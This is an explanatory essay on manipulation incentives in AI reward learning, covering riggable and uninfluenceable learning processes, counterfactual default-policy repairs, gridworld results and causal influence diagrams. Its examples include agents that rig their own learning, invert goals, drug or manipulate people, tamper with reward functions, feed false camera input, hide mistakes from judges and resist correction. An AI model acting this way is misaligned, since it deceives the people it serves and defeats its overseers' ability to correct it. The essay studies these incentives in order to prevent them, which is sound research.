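Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, suggests an analogy with medical trials in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). A treatment can have no effect on average because it helps some patients and harms others, or because it has no effect on any patient. Carey guesses that unriggable processes are like the first kind of treatment and uninfluenceable processes are like the second. The example of the parents fits this analogy well. If the child asks the mother instead of the father, the answer changes from "doctor" to "banker" in BD and from "banker" to "doctor"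 in DB. These changes cancel out on average if BD and DB are equally likely, but the child's choice still determines the answer in each environment.

### Reversing the goal without changing the odds

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show why effects that cancel out on average can still matter. A coin flip decides which side the AI plays. With heads, it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. With tails, it plays black, and the two scores are swapped. Before the flip, the AI can invert its reward function. It then still plays the side the coin picks, but is rewarded as if it were playing the other.

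The process is unriggable, because the white reward function has a probability of 50% whether or not the AI inverts its goal. But it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one. Suppose there are no draws, and the AI would win half its games if it tried to win and lose all of them if it tried to lose. Its expected reward is then 0.5 if it leaves its goal alone and 1 if it inverts it, so its best policy is to invert its goal and lose on purpose.

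Each reward function remains as likely as before, but the AI changes which situation each one goes with. A player with the white pieces now wants black to win. The learned goal is therefore the opposite of the intended one in every game, and a developer who checked only how often each goal occurred would see nothing wrong.

### Paying to steer the result

Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour, including policies that do badly under every reward function the AI is considering. Armstrong and colleagues show this by taking the case where BD is certain and adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under both reward functions. Under the banker's function, asking the mother is now worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. Under the doctor's function, they are worth 0 and 1. Asking the father is therefore better by 1 whichever function is correct.

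The child still asks the mother, because it will then adopt the banker's function and score 9, whereas if it asks the father, it will adopt the doctor's function and score 1. It would accept any penalty below 9 for the same reason. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", which means choosing a policy even though another is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function the process could select. They also trained agents on a small grid version of the example, and one of them went to the mother to ask a question whose answer was already certain.

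The robot with the two levers wastes effort in a similar way. If it scores the whole history by its final reward function, its best plan is to cook the pizzas and then walk over to push the cooking lever, which only makes cooking the right task after the fact. This plan gives 0.8 under the cooking function and −0.2 under the washing function. Stopping once the pizzas are done would give 0.95 and −0.05, which is better under both. But a robot that never pushes a lever still gives each function a 50% probability, so it values stopping early at only 0.45, the average of the two scores. *Reward function learning: the learning process* (2018) describes such actions as taken purely to "justify" what the agent has already done.

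If the learning process is unriggable, no alternative policy is certain to beat the AI's best policy under every reward function. If one were, we could pick a threshold for each reward function that the alternative always beats and the best policy never reaches. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function, and so to the same expected threshold. The alternative would therefore have a higher expected reward than the best policy, which is a contradiction.

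Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the AI's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but replaces the reward functions that the answers stand for, in a way that preserves weighted averages.

The proof constructs the relabelling from a point where two actions lead to different expected reward functions, which every riggable process must have. In the parents example, these actions are asking the mother, which leads to "banker", and asking the father, which leads to "doctor". The relabelling makes "banker" a function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and "doctor" a function that gives −1 and 0. The child gets 1 by asking the mother and 0 by asking the father, so it asks the mother, even though asking the father gives one more under both functions.

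The theorem leaves open that a riggable process may cause no loss with its actual reward functions. For example, without the penalty, the child who asks the mother loses nothing under either function. But a developer who relies on a riggable process depends on the details of the reward functions, which the AI is still supposed to be learning.

### Why the unriggable case is fragile

An influenceable process stays unriggable only while certain probabilities happen to balance. For the child, P(BD) must equal P(DB). Armstrong points out in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* that almost any extra information can break this equality. His example is a robot in the child's position that finds a parent's diary.

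Suppose all four environments are equally likely and the mother's diary reveals what she would say. If she would say "banker", the robot can ask her and be sure of that answer. If she would say "doctor", it can ask the father instead, who still has a 50% chance of saying "banker". Reading the diary first therefore raises the robot's chance of becoming a banker from 50% to 75%. With a reward of 10 for banker and 1 for doctor, its expected reward rises from 5.5 to 7.75. The process is now riggable, even though everything in the diary is true and the rule for learning from the parents hasn't changed.

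The process with the diary was riggable from the start, because the definition covers every partial history, including the one in which the robot has just read the diary. A developer can therefore wrongly conclude that a process is unriggable by leaving out a source of information that the AI can reach. This mistake seems hard to avoid with real people, since an AI that knows people well can often predict how someone would answer in different moods, or which of two people would give the more convenient answer.

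Armstrong contrasts this with a case where a ghost has its own opinion about the robot's career. The ghost possesses whichever parent the robot asks and answers for them. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the robot sees each combination of question and answer with the same probability as before. But now a single fact determines both parents' answers. If the robot finds the ghost's diary, its expectations of the two parents' answers change by the same amount, so it still gains nothing by choosing which parent to ask. The process is uninfluenceable, and it stays unriggable when the robot learns more.

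### How far the two properties coincide

The ghost is an instance of a partial converse that Armstrong and colleagues prove. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history, although it may need a larger set of environments. The AI also assigns the same probabilities to its observations under both processes, so the same policies are best. This is why Armstrong says unriggable "almost" implies uninfluenceable.

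The uninfluenceable process isn't unique, and it may make little sense as an account of what anyone wants. For the child with four equally likely environments, Armstrong and colleagues give a version with no ghost that keeps the environments and assigns each one a mixture of the banker's function R_B and the doctor's function R_D. The last column uses the rewards of 10 and 1.

| Environment | Assigned reward function | Reward |
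|---|---|---|
| BB | 1.5 · R_B − 0.5 · R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | 0.5 · R_B + 0.5 · R_D | 5.5 |
| DB | 0.5 · R_B + 0.5 · R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 1.5 · R_D − 0.5 · R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD. The functions assigned to those environments average to R_B, and the average reward is 10. If she says "doctor", the possible environments are DB and DD, whose functions average to R_D, and the average reward is 1. The father's answers work the same way. So the child behaves as it did before, and the contradiction disappears because the correct function in BD is now a compromise. But in DD, where both parents recommend medicine, the supposedly correct function subtracts half of the banker's reward, which neither parent asked for.

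The converse also applies to the chess game. Since the best policies are the same, the AI inverts its goal under the equivalent uninfluenceable process too. In the general construction, each environment separately specifies how the coin lands if the AI inverts its goal and how it lands if the AI doesn't, as if there were two coins. If the coin must land the same way in either case, as an ordinary coin would, the original process is influenceable. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the larger set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. A claim that a process is uninfluenceable therefore depends on which environments are included.

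### When the AI changes the human

No parent changes their mind in these examples, so a developer who looked only for changes in the human would miss the selective asking that the test detects.

But the formulas contain no term for the human's cognitive state, so altering a person counts the same as asking someone else. Suppose there is one person instead of two parents, and the AI can ask them either as they are or after giving them a drug that scrambles their preferences. If "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely in both cases, the process is unriggable, for the same reason that Armstrong's robot could make a human answer at random without shifting the odds.

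The AI may also have a reason to do this. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm the correct reward function or pick one at random. If the learning process accepts both as evidence, randomising counts as artificial learning, which is attractive when real learning is slow or incomplete. The stricter definition excludes the drug for the same reason it excludes the disagreeing parents. If the person would have said "banker" without the drug and says "doctor" with it, a fixed rule would have to make both answers certain in the same environment.

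An uninfluenceable process can still be bad. *Reward function learning: the learning process* lists a process that never learns anything, one that finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite, and one that follows an infant's random answers. All three are uninfluenceable because the definition doesn't specify which facts the AI should learn about.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI whose reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles, and which is certain from the start that this function is correct. Nothing the AI does can change what it learns, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. But the AI has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter concludes that uninfluenceability doesn't have the effect its name suggests, and that a better property would need a model that separates the teacher's mind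 from the rest of the environment. The objection is right, but it concerns the events that the reward function scores, while the definitions of Armstrong and colleagues restrict only the evidence that selects the function.

The definitions are also very demanding when the evidence comes from people. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process humans can modify while the AI is running will "almost certainly be riggable". Armstrong explains why in the discussion under *Reward function learning: the learning process*. When an AI asks people about their preferences, it learns something about them, they learn something about themselves, and they form preferences they didn't have before. He thinks that nobody can cleanly separate these effects, and that forming new preferences is essential because existing ones are so contradictory and incomplete.

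Another commenter in that discussion proposes designing the AI to avoid the problem. The part that estimates human values would obey conservation of expected evidence, so it could never predict that a series of questions would raise the score of some outcome on average. The AI would then expect no benefit from asking manipulative questions. Armstrong replies that this is exactly his definition of unriggable. As in jessicata's heroin example, the AI would behave well partly because it could not foresee some of its effects on people, but those effects would still occur. The commenter who raised the problem of smiles similarly argues that if people's answers clearly can be influenced, an AI that assumes otherwise has strange beliefs about its environment and may act on them in unsafe or wasteful ways.

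In 2015, Armstrong warned that a full solution might be too restrictive, since nobody yet had a general agent with the required features. In 2018 posts, he suggested accepting a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, which would require a way to measure the rigging. The 2020 paper instead describes how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the AI learn what the human would have said if the AI had followed a default policy.

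## Learning from what the human would have said without the AI

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the repair with the example of an envelope. Suppose a developer tells a new AI to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the AI properly obeys this instruction, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because the message already exists and the AI can only find out what it is. If the developer instead tells the AI to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the AI can easily rig the process by writing the message itself.

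In the third version, the AI is to maximise the reward function that somebody would have written in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The process is uninfluenceable again, and unlike in the first version, the writer has another hour to think.

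### Repairing any learning process

The general method replaces "if nobody had turned the AI on" with a default policy π, which the designers choose. They also need a reward-learning process, which can be as riggable as they like. For each environment μ, they work out what that process would have concluded if the AI had followed π from the start:

P_π(R | μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) · P(R | hₙ)

The sum runs over complete histories. The first factor is the probability that the default policy produces a given history in that environment, and the second is the original learning rule. The result doesn't depend on the policy the AI actually follows, so it is a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires.

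If the default for the child seeking career advice is to ask the mother, the child learns what the mother would say, whichever parent it talks to. Reading her diary is then harmless, because it only reveals her answer sooner. In the chess game, if the default is to leave the goal alone, the coin flip determines the reward function and the AI gains nothing by trying to invert it.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to an AI that keeps receiving feedback from a user. For each plan it considers, the AI predicts what will happen and what feedback it will get. It uses these predictions and its past experience to estimate what feedback it would have received if it had followed a policy that the designers know to be safe. An ordinary reward model turns that hypothetical feedback into a reward function, and the AI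 uses this function to score the events it predicts under the plan. Everitt and Hutter credit Armstrong and O'Rourke with independently proposing this use of counterfactuals in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), which surveys ways to stop an agent from manipulating events such as its own shutdown.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, the AI should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. The map has an expert, who gives correct feedback, and a fool, who rewards collecting either. The AI has explored the whole map and met both of them, but the safe policy stays in the left half, where it can reach only the expert. The AI therefore uses the expert's feedback.

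An AI that tries to infer the user's true preferences directly needs a model of how reliable feedback is in every situation, including those where it has tampered with the user. Mistakes in that model may matter less for the counterfactual AI, which can take the hypothetical feedback at face value because a safe policy produced it. But this doesn't correct errors in the feedback that the AI didn't cause. With a carelessly designed reward model, the AI will still confuse means with ends, as with the woman who eats vegetables for her health.

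### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money worth 10 under the banker's reward function is directly north of the agent, and a stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor's is directly south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. Until then, it gives each reward function a probability of 50%.

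A standard agent used this rule unchanged. For the counterfactual agent, the default policy was to go east three times, which leads to the mother and then into the wall. The counterfactual agent's correct reward function is therefore the one the mother would name.

Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. There were 36 states because an agent could be on any of 12 squares and believe in the banker's function, the doctor's function or an equal mixture. The agents explored at a rate of 10%, and Armstrong and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table shows the expected reward of each agent's best policy. The last column shows the standard agent's score when judged by what the mother would have said.

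| What the agent knows about the parents | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

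In the first row, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent first takes four extra moves to walk to the mother and back, just to ask her a pointless question. It can predict her answer, but its learning rule counts only answers it has received.

In the second row, the standard agent does not ask, because any answer would commit it to the doctor's function, under which it could get at most 0.7 after visiting the father. If it stays undecided and takes the money, it expects half of 10, minus the penalty for one move. But both parents would have named the doctor's function, and under that function this policy gets only the penalty.

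In the third row, the standard agent goes wrong by asking the nearer parent, the father. Visiting him saves two moves, so the agent's own estimate is higher than the counterfactual agent's. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3 by the mother's answer. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and the repair makes no difference.

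The results in the first two rows don't depend on which parent's answer is correct. Going straight to the money beats the detour under both reward functions, and in the second row the parents agree. The third result depends on whose answer is correct, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that the counterfactual process is. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The experiment therefore shows that the repair makes an agent follow the chosen source, without establishing that the mother was the right source to choose.

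### Who chooses the default

The designers choose the default policy, and the formula works with any policy. If the default is to drug someone before asking what they want, the AI will learn what the drugged person would have said, and the learning process will still be uninfluenceable.

A cautious default can also fail. Suppose the designers of the gridworld agent had made "go north" the default. That policy never visits a parent, so the repaired process would give each reward function a probability of 50% in every environment. The agent would take the money even when both parents would have said "doctor", which is the behaviour the repair was supposed to prevent. Doing nothing is a reasonable default only if people would say what they want without being asked.

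At the other extreme, the default could be a policy that aims only to learn. It would gather more information, but an AI with no other goal might be dangerous, and its questions would influence the human. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the safe policy in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level. This limits what the default can do to people, but someone still has to decide what it should ask them.

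The choice of default counterfactual matters more for some values than for others. In the comments on *uninfluenceable agents*, Armstrong says that an AI learns the same thing about narrow, everyday values under many counterfactuals, but what it learns about ambitious, long-run values depends much more on the counterfactual's details. The choice of default may therefore determine what the AI learns about those ambitious values.

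*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a post about AIs that could give people almost any values through drugs, surgery or extreme propaganda, says it is "not fully clear how to define counterfactual preferences" and tries to do without them. If an AI steers a person towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, rescaling the candidate reward functions should change which values it tries to instil. A learning process whose result is very sensitive to such rescaling is therefore suspect. This test misses the case where the AI turns the person into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests, because that plan could work under a wide range of scalings.

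### How the AI could know

The gridworld agent can learn what the mother would say by asking her. Under other defaults, the AI has to infer the answer from different evidence, and how much it can infer depends on its beliefs. If the parents always agree, the agent can learn the mother's answer by asking the father. But if all four combinations of their answers are equally likely, the father's answer is no evidence of hers, and the counterfactual agent has to walk the extra distance to ask her.

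A running AI can never observe what would have happened if nobody had turned it on. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Paul Christiano warns that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. An AI has overwhelming evidence that it is on, so if it reasons from the assumption that it is off, it may conclude that its records are fake instead of making a sensible guess about the envelope. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues avoids this conditioning by running the default policy separately in each possible environment. But the AI then needs environments that specify how people would behave under a policy it never followed.

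Everitt and Hutter argue that the AI can estimate what the human would have said without it if the causes of people's feedback are learnable and work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. These assumptions are plausible over an hour, but less so over a year. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, study a related difficulty outside value learning. They ask how a recorded sequence of events would have gone if the decision-maker had acted differently. As the hypothetical events diverge from the recorded ones, the record may stop carrying any information about them. The estimate is then only a prediction of what such actions generally lead to, rather than of what would have happened in this case.

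After a year with an assistant, a user has read, bought and learned things that they wouldn't have otherwise. Even with detailed information about the user, the assistant may have to guess from people in general what this person would have been like without it. Kazemi and colleagues keep the hypothetical events close enough to the recorded ones for the record to stay relevant, and they could still find near-optimal policies in their experiments. A designer of a value learner could similarly choose a default close to what the AI actually does. This would make it easier to predict what the human would have said, but the comparison would remove less of the AI's influence.

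For systems that answer questions, experiments can supply the missing cases. Everitt and Hutter mention a 2017 proposal by Armstrong to decide at random whether the user reads the system's answer. When nobody reads it, the developer can see what happens without its influence. This is much harder with an assistant that acts all day, because users would have to go without it for as long as the default is supposed to last.

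Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic repair that needs only forward predictions. Let e(h) be the average reward function the AI expects to learn if it follows the default from history h onwards. Whenever the AI takes an action a, the repair adds a correction to the reward function it ends up with:

T(h, a) = e(h) − Σ P(o | h, a) · e(hao)

This correction cancels any expected shift caused by the action. The child, for example, knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother is the default. The correction for asking the father is R_B − R_D. When he says "doctor", the child's reward function becomes R_D + (R_B − R_D) = R_B, so the choice of parent no longer changes what the child learns.

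However, the corrected functions can be odd. Suppose the default action always leads to R, while another action leads to R or R′ with equal probability. After the correction, the second action leads to either 1.5R − 0.5R′ or 0.5R + 0.5R′. In the first case, the AI works against R′, though no evidence suggested that R′ was bad. The method also makes a process unriggable without making it uninfluenceable, so it does not stop the chess player from inverting its goal.

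Under the counterfactual repair, the AI's only motive to affect the feedback is to get better evidence of what the human would have said. Everitt and Hutter note that it might do this by forcefully interrogating the user. The reward function it learns can also give it a reason to change people. If Alice, left alone, would have asked for help to eat well, the AI gains nothing by soothing her into wanting fast food, but it may benefit from frightening her away from it, unless the learned reward function also counts her fright as bad.

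### A human without the AI's help

Removing the AI's influence on the hypothetical human also removes its help. The AI would therefore faithfully learn preferences that people hold only because they lack experience, such as those of a film viewer who has never tried a thriller or a gambler who avoids the better slot machine after one unlucky result.

A comment on *simplified explanation of stratification*, a post about an earlier form of counterfactual learning, suggests a way to allow for help. Suppose that, without interference, a person's beliefs about their own utility function would converge on some function u\*. The AI helps them learn if its action makes them give u\* a higher probability at a given time than they would have if it had done nothing:

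P_H(u\* | action a) > P_H(u\* | no action)

The AI can then speed up the person's learning without changing where it ends. This works for someone who would have discovered thrillers eventually, but not for the gambler, whose beliefs would settle on the wrong machine without the AI. By this definition, an AI that corrected the gambler's mistake would be hindering them.

Designers could build teaching into the default policy, for instance by having the AI show the gambler each machine several times before asking. The human in the comparison would be better informed, but partly because of lessons the designers had chosen. The designers would also have to choose when the hypothetical human answers. A later date gives the person more time to learn, but the answer is harder to predict, and Alice might have gone back to fast food by then without any AI. An objective that scores events by the evaluations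 a person would have come to hold without the AI requires tracking these hypothetical changes at every step.

In the gridworld, asking a parent means entering a square, and the parent always gives one of two answers. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a real system would need definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they leave aside as part of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. A definition of asking would also have to cover wording, because of framing effects. For example, a default policy that mentions a treatment's survival rate can lead to a different reward function from one that mentions its death rate. The repair prevents the AI from choosing the more convenient wording, but it makes permanent whatever bias the designers' wording introduces.

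### Being uninfluenceable or being correctable

These decisions matter more because designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, as Armstrong and colleagues concede. A process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because they correct it in response to what the AI does.

The counterfactual process avoids this by counting only the corrections people would have made under the default. For example, a household robot might find that the fastest way to tidy a room is to throw everything away, and its owner might tell it to stop. If the robot had done nothing, the owner would have had no reason to say this. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update for this reason. That is a serious loss, since such corrections are the main reason to let an AI learn while it acts.

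The robot can sometimes still learn from the correction. If the default policy would have asked the owner about throwing things away, the owner's real complaint is good evidence of what they would have said, and the robot will act on it. Everitt and Hutter rely on this when they argue that counterfactual agents accept correction, as long as the AI's model uses real feedback to update its predictions of hypothetical feedback. They add that such an agent has a reason to keep its channel to the user working, because it needs the evidence. It should also hesitate to build helper agents that it can't redirect, because it expects to learn more about its own objective. The approach is weak against exploits that nobody foresaw, because nobody will have given the default policy a question about them.

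As a remedy, they propose letting users replace the learning process and designing the AI to plan as if this will never happen. The AI then has no incentive to resist or cause a replacement. If counterfactual learning goes wrong, users can switch to a process that always returns the AI's current reward function, and then update that function directly. But the AI also has no particular incentive to keep replacement possible, so users must protect that option by other means.

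A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* has developed a similar approach, called counterfactual planning, for building agents that are designed to ignore certain facts about their surroundings. The commenter guesses that for a real machine, being uninfluenceable might mean having no incentive to hack its own hardware to change the reward function stored there, but isn't sure this reading works. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" while remaining easier to specify and to modify as it runs.

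## Finding incentives to influence with causal diagrams

An AI can have a reason to change a person even if its learning process is uninfluenceable, as with the AI that drugs its teacher to produce smiles. To catch such cases, a developer has to trace every route from the AI's actions to its reward and check whether any runs through the person. A causal influence diagram shows these routes.

### Drawing a recommender

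The diagram has three kinds of node. A square stands for a decision the AI makes, a diamond for a reward it tries to maximise, and a circle, or chance node, for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision from something the AI knows when it makes that decision. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a person's opinions before and after the AI acts need separate nodes.

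*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses the example of a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible from a user. The designers want the posts to suit the user's interests, but don't want the system to polarise the user so that their clicks become easier to predict. The causal diagram has five nodes connected by six arrows. The decision node is which posts to show, and the reward node is the number of clicks. The three chance nodes are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.

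| Arrow | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions → model of original opinions | Solid | The model depends on what the user thinks at the start |
| Model of original opinions → posts | Dotted | The system consults the model when it picks posts |
| Original opinions → influenced opinions | Solid | Later opinions develop from earlier ones |
| Posts → influenced opinions | Solid | Posts can change the user's mind |
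| Posts → clicks | Solid | Some posts attract more clicks than others |
| Influenced opinions → clicks | Solid | What the user thinks affects what they click |

The drawing contains no numbers, so to calculate anything from it, a modeller has to add a rule for each circle and diamond. The rule gives the probability of each value the node can take, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The AI's policy is the rule for the square, and it can depend only on the nodes with dotted arrows into the square.

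### The instrumental control incentive

In this diagram, a post attracts clicks directly and also changes the user's opinions, which affects further clicks. Everitt and colleagues imagine separating these effects. The system would show the posts that its best policy picks, but the user would have the opinions that some other posts would have given them. If this would change the expected number of clicks, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

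In general, let d\* be the decision under a best policy, d an alternative decision, and X(d) the value that node X would take under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best policy, some alternative d makes

E[U(d\*, X(d))] ≠ E[U(d\*, X(d\*))]

where U is the total reward and E is its expected value. The right side is simply what the best policy earns. On the left, X behaves as if the AI had chosen d, while everything else follows from d\*.

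A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the site the first time they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking a link to a post about cats. For pandas the chance is only 40%, but one panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they will click every later link to one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts get 0.97, so the best policy is to show pandas. If the recommender showed pandas but the user had the opinions that cat posts would have given them, every panda link would have a 40% chance of a click and the expected number of clicks would fall from 2 to 0.66. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion of pandas.

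Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone can rule out such incentives. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows every arrow forwards, runs from the decision to the reward through X. In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. The original opinions also affect clicks, and the system would benefit from choosing them, but no directed path leads from the posts to them. *Incentives from a causal perspective* compares this to a Mr Jones who would like to control the weather, but whose decision doesn't affect it. An earlier definition counted such cases as incentives, so a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the definition to things the AI can affect.

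A path is necessary because the two sides of the formula are equal without one. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the AI does, so X(d) and X(d\*) are identical. If no path leads from X to the reward, X may differ but the reward won't. Similarly, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its formal definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward.

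### What the test cannot show

Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show that any diagram with a path through X is compatible with some set of probabilities that creates an incentive, but not that a particular system has those probabilities. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another. If users clicked on pandas at the same rate however they felt about them, the path would still be there, but there would be no incentive. Everitt and Hutter therefore use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent.

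The test also doesn't show how strong an incentive is or whether a system will act on it. For example, a recommender that has only ever shown cats can't learn about the panda trick.

A claim that an incentive is absent is reliable only if the diagram is correct. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only one has the right causal arrows and so gives the right incentives. A good statistical fit therefore doesn't prove that a diagram is correct. Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. This is true of the arrows into the reward, but the arrows between posts, opinions and clicks are claims about the user's psychology, which the designers didn't choose. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to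 represent in a diagram. An AI that changes how a person learns, for instance by shortening their attention span, causes this kind of change.

Even so, the test suggests a way to redesign the recommender. Designers can reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, which removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the reward. In the panda example, the recommender's expected reward would then be 0.97 clicks for showing cats and 0.66 for showing pandas, so it would show cats and get about one fewer real click per user.

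The separate model's predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post. The commenter who mentioned pandas thinks this would work but would leave much less training data. Real recommenders rely mainly on past clicks for information about people and have to pool data from many users, which makes it hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

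### Tampering with the reward function and with feedback

In value learning, the AI can also affect the reward function, so that function needs its own node at each time step. Everitt and Hutter call improper changes to the function "reward function tampering". The AI might alter the program that computes its reward, which they call "wireheading", or interfere with the human feedback that trains the program, which they call "feedback tampering".

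The example is another grid with rocks and diamonds. The AI should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the AI passes the user, the user corrects the function. The grid also has two squares that let the AI switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the most reward by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting all the rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, this incentive appears as a path from the AI's action through the later reward function to the reward.

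Everitt and Hutter contrast this with tampering that leaves the reward function unchanged but gives it false information. In another version of the grid, the AI can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real diamonds. An AI that depends on human judges could do something similar by hiding its mistakes from them. A reward based on the AI's own beliefs would remove the benefit of the pictures, but only if the reward function could interpret those beliefs accurately.

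One way to prevent reward function tampering is to make the AI judge its plans by its current reward function. The result depends on whether the AI anticipates later changes to that function. An AI that anticipates them avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks. An AI that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user or step on the switches, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

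### When a person becomes a means to reward

In these grids, what the user wants never changes. We can represent a human who can change by adding a node for their cognitive state, with an arrow to it from the AI's action. Whether the person becomes a means to reward then depends on the objective.

| What the AI maximises | Path through the person | Possible reason to influence them |
|---|---|---|
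| Reward from a function that people keep training | Action → person → feedback → reward function → reward | To get a function that is easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction of whatever the person wants at the time | Action → person's wants → reward | To create wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Reward from its current function, anticipating changes | Action → person → feedback → later function → AI's later actions → reward | To prevent a correction |
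| Reward from its current function, ignoring changes | None through feedback | None through feedback |
| Reward from the function people would have taught it under a default policy | Only through what the AI learns and then does | To get better evidence |

The second row describes Alice's assistant. If her wants were fixed, no arrow could lead to them from the assistant's actions, and her answers would affect its reward only through its later decisions. Everitt and Hutter show that an AI with this diagram has only one reason to influence someone's answers, which is to make them more informative. If the assistant can change what Alice wants, the same objective gives it a reason to do so. A developer can break the path in the top row by using each round of feedback only to train a new AI from scratch, so that no AI benefits from influencing its judges.

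The last two rows offer limited reassurance because they depend on Everitt and Hutter's assumption that the reward function is private to the AI, meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This may be reasonable for a file on a computer, but people's beliefs and wants affect the world through their actions. Suppose a household robot has a fixed reward function for keeping a room tidy. It never expects new feedback, but it can still benefit from persuading its owner to throw away half their belongings. The causal path runs from the robot's action to the owner's wants, then to the state of the room and then to the reward, without passing through the learning process.

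Ward (2021) points out in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that the AI that influences a person may also be different from the one that learns from them. Suppose a shopper has an assistant that learns their tastes from what they do, and a shop has its own AI. If the shop's AI can get the shopper to linger over expensive brands, the assistant will learn to buy them. The causal diagram then has a path from the shop's AI through the shopper's behaviour and the assistant's decision to the shop's profit. Ward's definition of a manipulation incentive requires this path and one from the shop's AI to the assistant's reward. The assistant may have no incentive to influence the shopper, so a developer who drew only the assistant's diagram would miss the incentive of the shop's AI.

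Giving the human judges more help doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* considers scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge a system in training. The test still shows an incentive for that system to deceive or manipulate them. If the help comes from tools that examine the system's internal workings, the system may also have an incentive to disguise those workings. This last conclusion depends on counting the internal workings as part of the system's decision, an assumption the post later questions.

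### Path-specific objectives

To write a reward function that penalises bad influence, a designer would have to specify which beliefs and wants people ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose giving the AI no credit for any effect that runs through the part of the person the designer wants to protect. They call this part "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easily damaged by deliberate action. Their example is political beliefs, since designers may not know which beliefs are best, or may think it wrong for a machine to promote any.

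The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide which parts of the world are delicate, and call them Z.
2. Choose a default action ā and predict how Z would develop after it, written Z(ā).
3. For each action a that the AI could take, simulate the effect on everything else while Z follows the default prediction.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected reward in the simulation, E[U(a, Z(ā))].

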